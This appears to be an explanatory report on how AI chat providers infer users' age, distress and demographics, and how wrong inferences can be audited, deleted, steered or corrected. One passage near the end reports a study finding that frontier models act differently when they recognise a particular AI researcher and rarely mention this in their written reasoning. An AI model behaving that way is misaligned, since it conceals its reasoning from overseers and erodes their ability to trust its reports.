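Groups can sometimes reveal a pattern. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes over posts that platforms had left up. The posts were mostly in Slovak and attacked Roma people, migrants and others. The Centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the disputes it reviewed. This suggests that the platforms moderate Slovak poorly, although the figure is not an error rate either, because digiQ chose the posts. A teachers' union could similarly collect cases of members whom ChatGPT mistook for pupils.

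To find out how often the classifier is wrong, a provider has to check people selected at random, because even tens of millions of appeals cover only the people who complain. A random sample of about 1,070 flagged accounts would be enough to estimate the share that belong to adults to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence.

The provider would still have to learn the true ages. Suppose it offers an easy age check to 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, and 700 accept, of whom 200 turn out to be adults. Then between 20% and 50% of the flagged users are adults, depending on whether those who declined were all minors or all adults. Publishing even that wide range would give the public more information than OpenAI has so far. Checking a second sample, of accounts the classifier did not flag, would show how many children it misses.

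To check inferences about distress, several clinicians could read a random sample of flagged conversations, with the users' permission. Frequent disagreement with the classifier would suggest that it is unreliable, though agreement would not prove what anyone felt. To check whether a model's answers vary with dialect, an auditor could send it matched requests in different dialects and publish any difference in quality.

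The largest platforms in the EU must already have an external audit each year, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark*. But these audits assess compliance with the Digital Services Act, and a company with a compliant complaints system can still have an inaccurate classifier. An auditor reporting error rates would have to explain how they chose the sample and determined whether each inference was correct, and give separate results for groups such as teachers or people writing in a second language.

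Providers could publish most of this safely, because a teenager learns little from knowing that 30% of flagged users are adults. Misuse detection needs more care, because if a report showed that the classifier missed half of one kind of attack, attackers would know what to try. The provider could publish how often it flags honest developers and give the figures on missed attacks only to a regulator or an auditor.

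An audit cannot restore the teacher's account. As Stewart notes, an applicant cannot use a population average to overturn her own rejection. But a high error rate would give a reviewer a reason to take the teacher's claim seriously, and might lead the provider to raise its threshold before the next teacher has to appeal.

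## How can a wrong inference be corrected, and what does that cost the user?

If the teacher wins her appeal, the provider still has to remove the mistake everywhere it is stored. This is easy for a label on her account and much harder for a profile built from months of chats. Some users also object to accurate inferences, and correction can't help them.

### What 18 users wanted

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Their software extracted facts from up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and drew inferences in six categories, including identity, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose an inference that stood out to them, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

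Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate. Most felt more curious than distressed, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

They rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of them, or roughly two thirds. They were also uncomfortable with 15 of the inferences they considered accurate, or 9%.

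Participants who found mistakes wanted them corrected. One had pasted in a job advert, and the software treated details from it as facts about that participant. Another complained, "I only asked you one time," after the software treated a single request as a habit.

The accurate but unwelcome inferences included one about legal records and gender identity, and others that revealed unpublished research. People wanted these inferences restricted, and they cared a lot about who would use them. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf.

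These percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT misjudges its users. Half the inferences were included because the software rated them as sensitive, and the other half because somebody found them striking. The participants were Americans, mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who would hate the exercise had little reason to volunteer. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may store quite different ones. Still, the study gives good reason to offer both remedies.

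### Labels and memories

An account label is the easiest inference to correct if the user can prove the relevant fact, as the teacher can through Persona. But if the check also wrongly suggests that she is under 18, OpenAI may keep the teen protections in place.

Stored memories take more work to correct. In June 2026, ChatGPT users became able to delete individual memories and rewrite the memory summary, but doing so does not delete any chats, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Memory summary controls added* (2026). OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* advises users who want to remove a piece of information to look for it in the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. A memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

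Suppose the teacher's profile lists her as a pupil because she asked homework questions. To remove the evidence for that line, she would have to delete months of lesson preparation. If she only rewrites the line, she keeps her work, but the evidence that led to the wrong inference also remains.

Even a thorough user may overlook what the assistant wrote. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and later deletes the messages that name the city. The assistant's other replies still reveal the location because it tailored them to Paris.

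Ohrimenko's solution is to record which earlier messages the model could see when it wrote each reply. To delete a message m, the system removes the set

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′₁) ∪ Dep(m′₂) ∪ …,

where m′₁, m′₂ and so on are the replies that the model wrote with m in view. So it deletes the message, the replies that may have drawn on it, the replies that may have drawn on those, and so on.

In one test, 100 simulated users each told a model ten facts about themselves and then asked it to forget one. Two small OpenAI models with an ordinary memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about the forgotten facts. With Ohrimenko's system, they answered 2.5% of them. A simpler method deletes every message with a similar meaning. To match Ohrimenko's system, it had to delete so much that the model could answer only about a quarter of the questions about facts the user wanted to keep.

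The test used a basic memory system and typed requests to forget, so it does not show how often ChatGPT's delete buttons fail. It does show that a model's statement that it will forget something is unreliable while the words remain available to it. Ohrimenko's system shows the model at most five earlier messages at a time, which lowered accuracy by five to seven percentage points on one test of ordinary recall but improved it on another.

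In the teacher's case, a provider could delete the first reply or profile entry that treats her as a pupil, along with everything that depends on it. Her homework questions would remain, so the system could again mistake her for a pupil.

Catching a wrong inference before it is stored takes less work than correcting it later. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag attributes that a conversation did not properly support, then sent those attributes back for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that human checkers accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. In a separate test, about four in ten of the attributes the model flagged were fine. These false alarms seem acceptable, because an unnecessary second check takes few of the provider's resources.

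### Copies that other people hold

A provider that uses an inference internally to choose advertisements can stop using it, but if it has sent the inference to another company, it has to ask that company to correct its copy. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the provider to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if the user asks. The user may then have to follow up with each recipient.

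OpenAI recommends disconnecting an app to stop ChatGPT from reading information in it, but this does not take back anything ChatGPT has already sent to the app.

Correcting a wrong inference cannot undo some of its effects. If an outside tool has already booked a cheap hotel because it inferred that the traveller had a low income, correcting the income does not change the booking.

Restricting an inference before it leaves the provider is therefore more useful than trying to recall it. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted OpenAI to ask before every transfer to a third party, and another wanted to check a tool's actions, at least at first. If the provider asked every time, people would learn to click through the prompts. It could instead ask once for each recipient and type of inference, with stricter defaults for sensitive types. Participants were less comfortable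 with the platform using inferences about relationships (3.11) than about interests (4.17), but their views varied too much to justify banning whole categories.

### Changing the model's picture of the user

A wrong inference is hardest to correct in the language model's own activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype that let people see and change what a chatbot had apparently inferred about them. They used Llama-2-Chat-13B, which anyone can download, because they needed access to the model's activations.

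They first had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or social class. After each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded Llama's activations, x. They then trained a probe for each category, which is a simple formula:

p = σ(θ · x).

Here θ is a list of weights learned from the examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 probability that the user is an adolescent. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

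To change the model's picture of the user, the researchers altered the activations while it was writing its answer:

x_new = x + N × v.

The direction v corresponds to the desired category, and N sets how strongly the model is pushed toward it. This could have strange effects. Llama's original answer included direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the answer was that there were no direct flights.

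The dashboard showed the probes' estimates beside the chat. A user could "pin" a value, such as male, and get a new answer. The researchers asked 19 people to use the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see the reason on the dashboard.

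Most participants liked having the controls, but five were uncomfortable with the chatbot inferring their demographic details. One participant said a poor person might not enjoy having to mark herself as poor to get a suitable answer. The participants were highly educated and mostly worked or studied in science and technology, so other people might react differently.

One woman got better answers after she pinned her gender to male on the dashboard. This let her work around the bias, but only by giving the model false information about herself. A right to correct wrong inferences would not have helped her, because the model gave her worse answers when it had her gender right, so the provider would have to fix the bias in the model.

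A commercial assistant might be able to offer the same controls. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar user models in several other downloadable chatbots, which suggests that Llama is not a special case. But later experiments show that it is hard to change one attribute without changing others. When Holmov and colleagues edited a newer Llama model's representation of the user, the targeted attribute changed in 78% of tests, but untargeted attributes also changed 37% of the time. If the teacher corrected her age this way, she might unknowingly change what the model inferred about her education.

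Yan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of a cue about race, gender or age from conversations that contained two such cues. In 7 of 18 settings, the edit significantly reduced recommendations associated with the targeted group, but it left the effect of the other cue intact in only three of those. The edit often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 percentage points. The researchers could not tell whether they had removed the information or only hidden its effect on the answers.

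A model may have no neutral setting to return to. In the three models that Holmov's group studied, the average representation of a user corresponded to a European man with a middle income, although the probes' confidence in those details was not very high. Removing whatever is specific to the teacher might only move the model's representation of her closer to that of such a man.

Providers also have a safety reason to limit these controls, because users who could edit a model's inference about their intent might get it to refuse fewer requests.

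### Does a corrected inference come back?

Most people can't edit a model's activations, but they can tell it who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether the effect of telling it lasts. Simulated users stated their age, gender, race or social class, then spent six rounds discussing foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a different group. For example, one simulated man talked about designing clothes.

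The three small models in the experiment usually retained what users had said about themselves, but stereotypes sometimes overrode it. Probes of Llama's activations indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For some groups of users, Gemma's activations pointed to the stereotyped group more often than to the one the user had stated. Users generally could not have discovered this by asking a question such as "What is my gender?", because the models' answers generally did not mention the stereotyped group.

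Steering the activations towards the user's stated identity worked well. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the user's own group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models' answers to less direct questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It therefore seems easier to replace a wrong inference with a correct one than to remove it, which is a problem for users who would rather not state their gender.

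These were small models, and the latest ones may retain corrections better. But providers cannot rely on a model's own account of what information it is using. *User awareness in frontier models* (2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognise a particular AI researcher, and that their written reasoning rarely mentions this. To find out whether a correction has worked, a provider has to compare the model's answers with and without the correction.

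A deleted inference could return to ChatGPT's memory because the system keeps drawing on old chats. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that the details ChatGPT takes from past chats can change over time. The teacher might delete "is a secondary school pupil" and find it in her summary again a month later.

A correction should last longer if it explains the evidence that caused the mistake. Suppose 90% of pupils and 5% of adults ask about homework most evenings (these rates are invented). Homework questions then multiply the odds that a user is a pupil by 0.9/0.05 = 18. But if 90% of teachers also ask about homework most evenings, the questions multiply the odds that a user is a pupil rather than a teacher by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so they don't help the system distinguish the two. Storing "is a teacher" is therefore better than only deleting "is a pupil".

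The same approach is less attractive for sensitive inferences, because a permanent note that a user is *not* suicidal would reveal to anyone who read it that the question had come up. She might prefer a general instruction not to use guesses about her health for personalisation, but ChatGPT might not always follow it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's figure that its memory system followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time in 2026 tests, up from 55.3% the year before.

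### What it costs to prove one's age

To get a wrong age label removed, the teacher may have to hand over something more sensitive than the label itself.

Taking a selfie is quick, but software can only estimate a person's age from it. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were usually larger for women, and they also varied with the quality of the photograph and the person's region of birth.

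The table shows what an average error of three years could mean. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, although real errors are less regular. Some newer systems are also more accurate.

| True age | Fails the check if the cut-off is 18 | Fails the check if the cut-off is 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 30% | 91% |
| 30 | Less than 0.1% | 9% |

With a cut-off of 18, 40% of 17-year-olds would pass as adults, so some services set a higher cut-off, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for a document. The teacher would probably pass either check, but a 20-year-old student would fail the stricter one nine times out of ten. Many of the adults whom an age classifier mistakes for minors are probably students like her, so the selfie check works worst for some of the people most likely to need it.

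Her alternative is to submit a document. OpenAI requires it to be valid and to show her full name, date of birth and photograph, but she may cover the identity number. A birth certificate without a photograph would not be enough, even though it proves her age. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that about 2.6 million American citizens of voting age, a little over 1%, had no government-issued photo ID. Others have an ID that has expired or shows a name they no longer use.

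Handing over a document also creates the risk that it will be stolen. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had gained access to data through one of its customer-service suppliers. The attacker may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age. These users had submitted their IDs to correct the kind of mistake that ChatGPT made about the teacher.

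Persona's promise to delete images within seven days should limit the damage from such a breach. If 2,000 people a day verified their age, an attacker would find about 14,000 people's images, compared with 730,000 if the company kept them for a year. But users have to trust the company to delete them. Tea, an app on which women share information about men, had told users it would delete their verification photographs, yet about 13,000 selfies and IDs leaked from it in July 2025. People whose images leak can't change their face or date of birth the way they could change a stolen password.

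Other ways of proving age reveal less.

| Proof | What the user reveals | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facial estimate on her own phone | Only the result, if the image stays on the phone | Errors near 18, and some people can fool it |
| Credit card check | Card details | Not everyone has a card, and a teenager may borrow one |
| Confirmation from a mobile operator | A phone number | The account may be in a parent's name |
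| School staff email address | Her employer | Fairly weak evidence, and useless to people without such a job |
| Digital proof of being over 18 | In principle, only that she is an adult | Somebody has to check her age first, and she needs a suitable device |

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, accepts that credit card checks, mobile operators' records and digital identity services can all be highly effective ways to check age. The European Commission published a design for an age-verification app in July 2025. A trusted organisation checks a user's age once and issues a digital proof, which the user can show to a website without giving a name or date of birth. This looks like the best long-term option, since the teacher would not have to show her passport to every company that misjudged her age.

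In the meantime, providers could accept several weak proofs together. In the earlier example, the teacher's staff email address left a 28% probability that she was a minor, which is too high for a provider with a 10% threshold. If she also passes a credit card check that adults are 20 times as likely to pass, the odds that she is a minor fall from 19 to 50 to 19 to 1,000, which is a probability of about 2%. She would get her adult account back without showing her face or a passport.

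This calculation assumes the two proofs are independent, but a teenager whose mother is a teacher might borrow both from her. The provider could still spare most adults the more intrusive check by asking for a document only when the evidence looks suspicious.

### When the user has only her word

No ID card or digital proof can show that a user understands chemistry or felt fine on a particular evening. Whether the user's word should be enough depends on what would happen if it were false.

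If an assistant has decided that the teacher understands little chemistry, it should believe her when she says that she teaches it. If she is exaggerating, she will get an explanation she can't follow, and she can ask for a simpler one. Making her take a test would be insulting and pointless. One exception is a patient who overestimates her understanding of a medicine, because she could take a dangerous dose, but a short warning for everyone would remove much of that risk. A claim of expertise is also weaker grounds for releasing information that could harm other people, because they would be the ones harmed if the claim were false.

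An inference of distress is harder to correct. In the earlier example, the woman writing about her divorce said she was fine, which lowered the probability of acute distress only from 50% to 40%. A provider could reasonably believe her for some purposes and remain cautious for others.

The rule for choosing an age threshold can also be used here. If missing a crisis is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessarily careful reply, the threshold is a 10% chance of a crisis, so a careful reply is justified even after she says she is fine. Keeping a note about her mental state for months is more intrusive than a careful reply and probably helps less. If wrongly keeping the note is as bad as wrongly deleting it, the threshold is 50%, and her saying she is fine is enough reason to delete it.

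People at risk might also learn to deny being distressed. If they did so as often as everybody else, the denial would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 50%. Deleting an old note would not stop the assistant from noticing new signs of danger, but some risks are visible only across several conversations, which is why OpenAI introduced safety summaries.

Letting the note expire soon seems better than arguing at length about whether she was distressed. The provider could keep the note for a few weeks with her objection attached, use it only to respond to a serious safety concern, and then delete it without anyone having to decide who was right. Distress often passes, and some participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted inferences to expire once they had served their purpose.

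Expiry could also help when the inference is true. One participant was upset to see an inference about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking a demanding course. It brought back memories of that time, and she had not expected the system to infer it. An expiry date might have spared her the reminder, provided the system did not infer the same thing again from her old chats.
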